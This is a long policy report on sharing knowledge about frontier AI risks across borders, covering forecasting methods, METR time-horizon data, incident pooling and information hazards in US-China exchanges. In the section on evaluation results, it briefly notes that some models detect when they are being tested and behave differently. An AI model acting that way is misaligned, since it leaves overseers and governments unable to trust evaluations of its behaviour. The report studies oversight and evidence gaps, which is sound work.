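# Sharing knowledge across borders to predict and manage AI risks

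## Who holds knowledge about AI risks and who has to predict them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents (programs that plan and act on a user's behalf) built on them. A few developers, nearly all American or Chinese companies, train these models, but over a billion people around the world use conversational AI every week. The developers know a good deal about what their models can do, how they fail and what is coming next. Governments, hospitals, banks and software maintainers elsewhere have to prepare for the consequences, relying mostly on what the developers choose to publish. Sharing knowledge across borders means getting more of this information to the people who have to prepare, without giving the dangerous parts to people who would misuse them.

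Predicting a risk is separate from managing it. A forecast is a dated or probabilistic statement that someone can later check, for instance that by the end of next year a freely downloadable model will find serious flaws in common software without help. Managing the risk means deciding what to do about it, how soon, and who will pay. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists forecasting as one tool for identifying risks, a step that comes before analysing and reducing them.

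The web browser Firefox shows how managing AI risks depends on predicting them. Its maker, Mozilla, fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, with advanced AI models searching the code, it fixed 423, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so anyone running old software has to decide how many engineers to hire, what to patch first and which machines to take offline. Those decisions depend on when attackers will have an equally good model. Emergency patching is sensible if that is three months away, but ordinary replacement may be enough if it is three years away.

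Outsiders could see part of the trend in public test scores. On CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known flaws in real software across 1,507 tasks, the best models' score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. But outsiders can't tell from a public score how the next unreleased model performs, how well its safeguards hold or when its developer plans to widen access. Developers gave only selected partner organisations access to the strongest of these models. Those partners could start patching before everyone else, who had to guess how much time they had to prepare.

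### What there is to know, and who knows it

Six kinds of knowledge matter most to a forecaster or risk manager.

| Kind of knowledge | Who normally holds it | Who needs it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and training inputs | Developers, cloud providers, chip suppliers | Forecasters estimating when the next jump in capability will come |
| Evaluation results (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do) | Developers, and sometimes an outside assessor or government institute | Governments and business customers judging whether a model is dangerous |
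| Behaviour in real use | Developers that host their own models, and firms that build products on them | Regulators and statisticians checking whether test results match real life |
| Incidents and near misses | Developers, the organisations using the system, victims, police and hospitals | Other developers and countries exposed to the same fault |
| Strength of safeguards | Developers and the testers they hire | Anyone estimating how much misuse will get through |
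| Plans for release or internal use | The developer's management | Agencies that need time to prepare |

The oldest basis for forecasts is the amount of computing used to train models, which has grown about fourfold a year since 2010 for the most notable ones. It has become a weaker guide because, as Bengio and colleagues found, recent gains come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Changes in how a developer refines a finished model are also much harder for outsiders to observe than a data centre, which they can photograph.

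Evaluation results have a different weakness, because companies largely design the tests of their own models. The United Nations panel notes that, apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Forecasters therefore need a good deal of context to use a score, and the developer usually holds that context too.

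The best source on how a system behaves in practice is the record of its use. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of what litigants and others can find out about AI systems, counts seven sources of asymmetry between companies and the people requesting information. It treats logs and operational traces as the primary evidence, and argues that access to the model and its training data, the usual focus of debate, does not settle how a system behaves. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have no such logs. The records are scattered among thousands of users, and nobody has a complete set.

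Incidents are the only kind of knowledge about AI risks that people outside the developer often have first. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A nurse in the region is far more likely to notice such an error than an engineer in California. The OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain public incident databases, and EU law will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are harder to collect because there is no victim to complain.

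Developers share the least about their safeguards and plans, especially for models they use internally and have not released. This secrecy matters more now that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up AI progress. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose information about these models' capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. However, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist. A legal power to demand records is of little use to officials who do not know which company to ask or which systems to ask about.

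### The evidence dilemma

The UN panel says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make consequential decisions, but it lags behind AI development and may arrive too late to inform them. Bengio and colleagues warn that a government may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if it acts too early, but may leave society exposed if it waits for conclusive evidence.

The panel cites research finding that the length of software tasks leading AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubled every four to seven months. Major legislation typically takes years. If a law takes two years to pass and the trend holds, leading systems will by then be able to complete tasks 11 to 64 times as long as when drafting began, and that wide range makes it harder for drafters to plan.

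Sharing knowledge solves only part of this problem, because some of the evidence doesn't exist yet. The panel says that the real extent to which AI could help someone create a pandemic remains poorly understood, and learning more will require new studies. Other evidence exists but is held by companies, such as usage logs, unpublished test results and records of recent safeguard failures. In these cases the dilemma is partly artificial, because a government waiting for evidence to become public may be waiting for something a company already has on file. The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and one of its remedies, tracking how systems behave after release, depends heavily on data that developers hold.

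### Why the harms travel and the facts do not

A company can train a model in one country, rent it out from a second and sell it in many others. Any harm may then occur far from where anyone built or tested the system. Bengio and colleagues add that a small number of models now underlie products in health care, finance and education across many countries, so one fault can appear in all of them at once.

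Information about the fault, however, stays in a company's records or in a confidential file at the regulator of the company's home country. Local conditions make this gap worse. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may not fit the way people are cheated locally. The panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that runs through mobile payments in a local language. A test in English at the company's headquarters would probably miss it. The country where the scam happens and the company that could stop it each have only part of the information they need.

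Disclosure alone is not enough. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical staff to assess the most capable models, so raw test results would be of limited use to them without expert interpretation.

### How concentrated development is

According to the panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. The figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled data from company announcements and other public sources up to early 2025. They estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in data of this kind as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure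 is opaque.

A newer estimate by another method points the same way. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and concluded in October 2026 that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggling makes these shares less certain. Epoch AI puts the chips smuggled into China through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even for a question as basic as who has the chips, outsiders have pieced together the answer from press releases and trade statistics.

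Computing power is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. China's share of the models, about a third, was twice its share of the computing power in the panel's figures. A forecaster who looked only at chips would greatly underestimate how much there is to learn from Chinese developers. Chip ownership is misleading too. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) indicates that most of the world's total does not go to frontier laboratories.

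The counts do show that a few private companies hold the knowledge about AI risks. Companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. These few firms can keep the rest of the world uninformed, but a small number of agreements to share knowledge could change that.

### Four widths of sharing

Publication is the widest form of sharing because anyone can read the result, including small countries with no influence over a developer. Rivals and attackers can read it too. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

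Confidential access for a third-party assessor is much narrower. An outside body examines a developer's models or records under a duty of secrecy and shares its judgement but not the underlying material. The UN panel points to the pharmaceutical and aviation industries, where rigorous independent assessment is standard. Some checks require this kind of access. For example, a tool that reads a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty needs data that ordinary users cannot see.

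A developer may also report to its own government. State laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Other governments, such as Kenya's or Indonesia's, see these summaries only if someone shares them.

The fourth level of knowledge sharing, between governments, has the least institutional support. The panel lists a network of national AI safety institutes among the existing venues, and finds these venues overall to be organized around particular themes, incomplete and ad hoc.

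According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 agreed to be open with the public and to share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments. The report's summary of the commitments does not specifically mention the governments of countries where harm might occur.

### From Bletchley to the present

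International work on the problem took shape in November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England and commissioned a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The UK government describes the interim edition as the international community's first joint effort to build such an evidence base. Companies made their commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris.

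On 26 August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created its own scientific panel by consensus. The second safety report came out in February 2026, in time for the summit in New Delhi. Two months later, models that could find software flaws were released with restricted access, which made unequal access to knowledge a practical matter for anyone with systems to patch. The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. In September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The panel's next annual report will inform a second UN dialogue in New York in May 2027.

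## Finding out what data a forecast of AI risk lacks

Forecasters can find out what data they lack by listing the facts a particular forecast depends on and checking which are public. This is more useful than a general request for openness, which rarely produces the specific number they need. For example, to put a probability on the earlier forecast about a freely downloadable model that finds serious software flaws, a forecaster needs to know how well the best closed models (those whose developers keep the trained parameters to themselves) find flaws today, how fast they are improving, and how many months the downloadable models are behind them. The first two depend partly on models that nobody outside the developer has seen. Measuring the third requires giving both kinds of model the same test.

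Other forecasting methods depend on other facts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, an American research organisation, covers the main methods. Language models drafted most of the text, which the human authors then checked and revised. The review is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, but forecasters use the same methods for narrower risks.

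### What each method needs

Trend extrapolation means collecting a series of measurements, fitting a line and extending it. The best-known series for AI is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then estimates the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. A stricter version uses a success rate of 80%.

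The method needs many models measured in the same way, but good measurements of the most capable models are becoming scarce. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which the American developer Anthropic released in February 2026, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. That interval spans almost four doublings. Each doubling has taken four to seven months, so this single measurement is uncertain by 15 to 26 months of progress.

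METR had recently enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the report on this update, concludes that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Limited staff and money account for some of the missing data. METR measures some releases late and skips others because its capacity is limited, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

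Statisticians have found METR's time horizon trend more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. This remains untested, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to check it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady doubling on METR's chart therefore doesn't guarantee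 a steady rise in the difficulty of the tasks AI systems can do.

Models that a developer has trained but not released leave a bigger gap in the trend data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic document had put the figure at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure was higher because it counted newer, unreleased models. The difference is well within the margin of error, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi, argues that it matters for the shape of the curve. A forecaster who had only the public models could reasonably have seen one jump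 and otherwise no change of pace.

Records of real use may show slower progress than the benchmark does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. Naam finds that AI handles far shorter tasks there than the extrapolations predict, and that the gap is growing. Anthropic has not released comparable data. At the end of 2026, a forecaster therefore has a benchmark trend that includes one company's unreleased models, plus usage figures from two other companies, and can't tell whether the gap reflects a difference between the companies or only between the measures.

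Compute-based models start from the computing power needed to train AI. The most influential, Biological Anchors by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimated how much computing the human brain does, or how much evolution took to produce it, and projected when developers could afford training on that scale. When the model came out in 2020, Cotra's central estimate for the arrival of AI that transforms society was around 2050. Two years later it was around 2040. A model by Tom Davidson adds a feedback loop in which AI does a growing share of AI research and so speeds up its own improvement.

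Such models need four main inputs: the computing used for past systems, the cost of hardware, the efficiency of training methods, and the share of research that AI already does. Developers often don't publish efficiency gains. Sarma and colleagues add that the most informative evidence on automated research, such as productivity figures and logs of code changes, is proprietary. Disclosure can't resolve uncertainty about the brain's computing power, though. Estimates of it differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in them can move the forecast by decades.

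Expert surveys need knowledgeable respondents and, above all, a precise question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, even though the two questions sound much alike. Respondents also have access to different information. An academic has to rely on published results, while an employee of an AI developer may know about stronger models but also has an incentive to play up what AI contributes.

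Crowd forecasts and prediction markets combine many people's estimates and need an outcome that outsiders can check. That is awkward when a developer decides the outcome. A forecasting survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' danger in four areas. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* recounts that OpenAI removed one of them, persuasion, from its framework in April, so the question had no answer. Nobody could settle a bet on how often a company's agents have near misses either, if only the company sees them.

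### An audit of the public record

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, found that the data did not fit together, and turned the attempt into an audit. Costa stopped adding evidence on 12 August 2026, with a record of 62 selected systems (27 closed and 35 open-weight), 12 benchmark versions, and 144 dated events such as releases, results and corrections. Forecasting capability from computing power requires systems for which both are known, so for the main check Costa counted the systems with both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

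There were seven. Costa's totals imply that every system in the sample had at least one of the two measurements, and that hardly any had both:

| Public data on the system | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Training compute only | 1 | 35 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 35 |

The 19 closed systems without a compute estimate include every closed system in the sample released in 2026. The seven that have one were released close together, and nobody chose them to represent different developers or designs. A trend line through them doesn't show whether computing power, better methods or a change in testing produced the improvement. A forecaster also can't assume that the gaps are random, because whether a developer publishes its compute depends on how and when it releases its models, and both are also related to capability.

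The two gaps need different remedies. Only the developer of a closed model knows how much compute was used to train it, so somebody has to persuade or oblige the developer to share the figure. Any tester with the tasks, the computing power and the staff can measure the time horizon of an open-weight model. METR left some models out of its current version because they were far behind the frontier when they came out. That sensibly saves effort if the aim is to follow the leading models, but a forecaster of flaw-finding models wants to know the delay between closed and downloadable models, and Costa's record contains no time horizon from which to work it out.

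The split between closed and open-weight models follows national borders only loosely. Costa gives no breakdown by country. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their main models, while the leading American developers mostly do not. Someone comparing the two countries will therefore often have a compute figure for the Chinese model and a time horizon for the American one. But Meta, Google and OpenAI have also released open-weight models, and Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed. An exchange that collected compute figures only from American companies and tested only Chinese models would still lack some compute figures and some time horizons.

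Costa also found that 52 of the record's 71 quantitative events (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme, and only six from peer-reviewed publications. By a standard measure of concentration, the record was about as varied as one drawn equally from 1.85 sources. The 52 METR figures appear to be two for each of 26 systems, one at 50% success and one at 80%, so they provide even less independent evidence than 52 separate figures would. Costa acknowledges that METR's openness about its methods made this analysis possible. But if METR's tasks have a flaw, most of the record has it too, so a second programme in another country would help forecasters more than another 52 figures from METR.

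All these percentages describe one author's sample, not all AI systems, and Costa lists four known systems that it omits. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records that the planned forecast needed, which probably explains why none lacks both measurements. Public records of AI systems in general may well have more gaps. Developers' own records may be much fuller, but an audit of public sources can't show what they contain.

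### Joining old and new versions of a test

When the best models come close to the top score, testers replace the test with a harder one, and forecasters have to join the two series. To see how safe that is, Costa took systems with results on both versions and fitted a line:

log(new score) = α + β × log(old score)

If β is 1, the new version multiplies every score by the same factor and the growth rate stays the same. For the seven systems that METR had measured with both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1, β was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old scale corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Progress that doubled the old horizon every seven months would double the new one every 5.8 months (5.0 to 6.9 months across the confidence interval). A forecaster who added the new figures to the old series without adjusting them would see an apparent speed-up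 in AI progress when METR changed its tasks.

The answer can also depend on the scale used for the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With scores expressed as log-odds, β was 0.976, which looks like a plain shift. With raw percentages, it was 1.312. MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options and requires more demanding reasoning, so there may be no single correct conversion between the two.

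With only six or seven systems, testers have an 80% chance of detecting a departure from β = 1 only if it is about 25% or more. Costa calculates that to have the same chance of detecting a 10% departure, they would need about 23 systems scored on both versions for MMLU and 31 for METR. A 10% departure would change a doubling time of seven months to 6.4 months. METR's current series covers only 26 systems in Costa's sample, so even retesting all of them on a new version would fall short of 31. The calculation assumes that the new systems' scores would be as noisy and as spread out as the old ones, and deliberately choosing weak, middling and strong systems could change the number needed considerably.

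This is one of the easier problems for an international exchange to work on. Costa proposes running a fixed panel of open-weight models on each new version of a test. Testers can store these models and rerun them indefinitely, whereas they can rerun a closed model only while its developer keeps it available. Institutes in several countries could do this without a developer's help. Costa also wants forecasters to state, next to any date, which version of a test they used, how much computing the model could use to answer, which systems link the cause to the effect, and how they will check the forecast later.

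### Pooling records of rare failures

Serious incidents are rare, so one developer's records may contain none. Pooling records should help most in such cases. Suppose a developer has run its agents for 10,000 agent-days (an agent-day is one agent working for one day) without a serious incident. If the daily chance of an incident is *p*, and each day is independent, the chance of 10,000 days without an incident is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The developer therefore can't conclude that the risk is zero, only that the daily rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

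If five such developers combine their records, they have 50,000 days without a serious incident, and the limit falls to about 3 in 50,000. For a hospital group that runs 100 agents all year, or 36,500 agent-days, the limit drops from about eleven serious incidents a year to about two. The developers can do this without new testing if they tell each other, or someone they all trust, how many days they have run and that no serious incidents occurred.

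Unreported incidents can easily spoil this improvement. If one of the five had one incident and did not report it, the correct 95% limit is about 4.7 in 50,000 days, 58% higher than the published limit. The problem gets worse if companies decide whether to take part after looking at their own records. Suppose ten developers each have 10,000 agent-days and a true rate of 1 incident in 10,000. By luck alone, three or four of them will probably have had no incident. If four such developers join the pool and the other six stay away, the pool has 40,000 days without an incident and a limit of 0.75 in 10,000. That is below the true rate, even though every member reported honestly. Developers therefore have to commit to reporting before they know what they will have to report.

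Pooling data from different systems can hide a riskier one even when every developer reports everything. Say four of the five developers have agents that almost never fail, and the fifth has agents that fail at a rate of 2 in 10,000 days. The fifth has about a one-in-seven chance of getting through 10,000 days without an incident. If it does, the pooled limit of 0.6 in 10,000 is correct for the five together, but the fifth developer's customers face more than three times that risk. They would do better to use that developer's own, looser limit of 3 in 10,000. A pool should keep each system's figures separate so that users can choose which to use.

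Two other assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. The calculation assumes that agent-days are independent, but thousands of copies of one model share the same faults, and a bad update can affect all of them at once. It also assumes that past results predict how the next model will behave, but incident-free days from last year's version are weak evidence about a new one with wider permissions. Members of a pool would have to report the number of days, the model version and the type of work. They would also have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, which is a problem for existing incident databases too.

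### How forecasts of AI have scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions). By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the question of when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome to which specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

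The forecasters expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did, so they weren't sceptical about all technology. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not occur. The result still matters to anyone organising an exchange of data, because even an expert's opinion may add little to a good, up-to-date data series.

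Forecasts for 2025 did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI scored 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
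| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. The largest misses on this list concern hacking, weapons and money, which would matter more to a risk manager than mathematics scores. Some respondents had expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because these might attract scrutiny, so they were forecasting disclosure as well as capability.

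The revenue question gives a rough idea of how much error missing data can add to a forecast. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on numbers from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a current figure would have raised a typical forecast to $19.2 billion at most. If the median forecaster had instead kept the same growth multiple, the forecast would have been about $22 billion. By these estimates, current data would have closed between a fifth and two-fifths of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the error came from forecasters not foreseeing that revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year.

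A more recent case concerns METR's series. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of the institute's regular panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and skilled forecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel was asked to predict the longest horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise in the median expert forecast, which covered eight months, had appeared in under three weeks. Anyone who had seen METR's measurement before publication would have known that most of the panel's forecasts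 were probably too low.

### Whether exchanging information helps

Exchanging arguments has not brought forecasters to agreement. The 2022 tournament tested whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and Sarma and colleagues report that specialists and superforecasters still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. They also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions in the tournament had a correlation close to zero with their views on existential risk, so it did not show whom to believe about the long term.

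Forecasters do change their views when new evidence comes out. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, first in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the difference between the groups. Nine months of public news may explain the change, but closer agreement doesn't show that either group is right. Wide differences remain on narrower questions. The panel's median forecasts for 2030 on one hard programming benchmark were low, yet a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

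There is better evidence that combining judgements improves accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though it did not beat trend extrapolation. Feedback also seems to help some people. In a series of benchmark forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

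None of these studies gave a developer's private data to half of the forecasters and withheld it from the rest, which would directly test how much such data improves forecasts. The case for sharing it rests on particular errors that earlier data would have reduced, such as the stale revenue figure and the Mythos result. That case is reasonable, but nobody can yet quantify the average gain. Sharing data could also make averaging forecasts less useful. Averaging works because people make different mistakes, and if everyone starts from the same dataset, they may all make the same mistake. An exchange can keep some of the benefit of averaging by collecting each participant's estimate before showing them the others'.

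### When developers are surprised too

Developers' data may be less worth obtaining if developers can't predict their own models even with it. METR's study of Anthropic drew on training data, results from unreleased models and staff interviews, yet METR still thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence, and METR changed its mind several times about what might slow progress down. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Insiders' impressions can be especially poor. Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

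But much of what outsiders are trying to forecast has already happened inside a company. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models in METR's study between July and October 2026, so it could test their abilities instead of predicting them. Those test results would greatly help a government trying to predict what the next public model will be able to do, even if Anthropic had no idea what would come after. Insiders' opinions are weak evidence, so it makes sense to ask for test scores, logs and dates instead. It would also help if developers wrote down what they expected of a model before training it and later shared how far off they were, since outsiders could then judge how much to trust the next prediction.

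Some uncertainty would remain even with complete openness. Economists and AI specialists disagree about what AI will do to jobs and growth, and Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that most of this disagreement comes from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI. Disagreement about how fast AI will progress matters less, so sharing test scores would not resolve most of the dispute. Even a long series of measurements doesn't show when its trend will break. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Forecasts can also change what they predict, for example by attracting investment or prompting a new law.

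For the forecast about downloadable models that find software flaws, sharing could supply the scores of the best unreleased models, and testers could measure how far behind the open-weight ones are. The forecaster would still have to guess whether a company that trains such a model will publish its weights, because the company may not have decided yet.

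## Deciding what can be shared without adding to the danger

Sharing an unreleased model's hacking score would improve the forecast about software flaws, but a rival government could also learn from it how good the other country's models are at breaking into computers. Anyone running an exchange has to weigh the benefit and danger of each item separately, because "safety research" covers everything from the definition of an incident to instructions for bringing out a model's most dangerous abilities.

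An information hazard is true information whose spread can cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes several forms. The obvious one is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. But a capable recipient may need only a general idea, or proof that something like a nuclear bomb is possible. Drawing attention to public information can also do harm, because it shows an attacker which of many options worries the defenders. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable and work harder to find it.

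*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief on unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts, focuses on two dangers of sharing information. The recipient may learn how to build a more dangerous system (proliferation). It may also learn how capable the other side's systems already are, even from a conversation purely about safety. If a developer mentions that it has started testing whether its models can help with a particular weapon, listeners may infer that the models can. A sudden tightening of security could give the same impression. Listeners may also guess wrong and overestimate their rival.

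### Why safety knowledge is often capability knowledge

Some techniques that make a model safer also make it more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. This can reduce harmful answers, but it also makes the model better at doing whatever its owner wants. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a developer could use the technique to promote Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality.

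RAND also describes less direct ways that sharing can add to the danger. Developers can use a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks to train a model to carry them out. Research into the inner workings of models, which scientists pursue largely to check that models are safe, has in a few cases inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer. The greater efficiency makes these designs easier to build for developers who are short of chips.

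Even a technique that only makes AI safer can add to the danger if it encourages its owner to take more risks. American officials saw this as a reason not to give Pakistan a technology for controlling nuclear weapons. They feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had firmer control over launches. RAND worries that China might likewise put slightly safer but still unreliable AI into military systems.

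*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it adds to capabilities. If a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Sheehan argues, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. This works for clear cases, but there is no common scale for the two percentages, and a small gain in designing pathogens matters more than a small gain in writing letters. A rougher test is to ask whether a developer that didn't care about safety would still want the technique. If so, an exchange should treat it as capability research. The research areas that Guest and Williams consider low-risk, such as detecting when a model behaves abnormally or preventing accidents when several AI systems interact, would mostly pass this test.

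### What rivals have shared before

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) begins with cases from other strategic technologies. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. RAND adds that earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped, and that a lack of such contact impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

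The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The aircraft may carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The observed country can inspect the aircraft before it takes off, or insist on supplying its own. Members therefore decide in advance how much detail the others will see. Countries could do the same with data about AI.

Rivals have also pooled money and skills in the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project, which is nine years behind schedule. These projects are less useful models for exchanging warnings and test results, because the partners were building something together. Bucknall and colleagues chose all these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that rivals can cooperate on sensitive technology but not how often such cooperation goes well.

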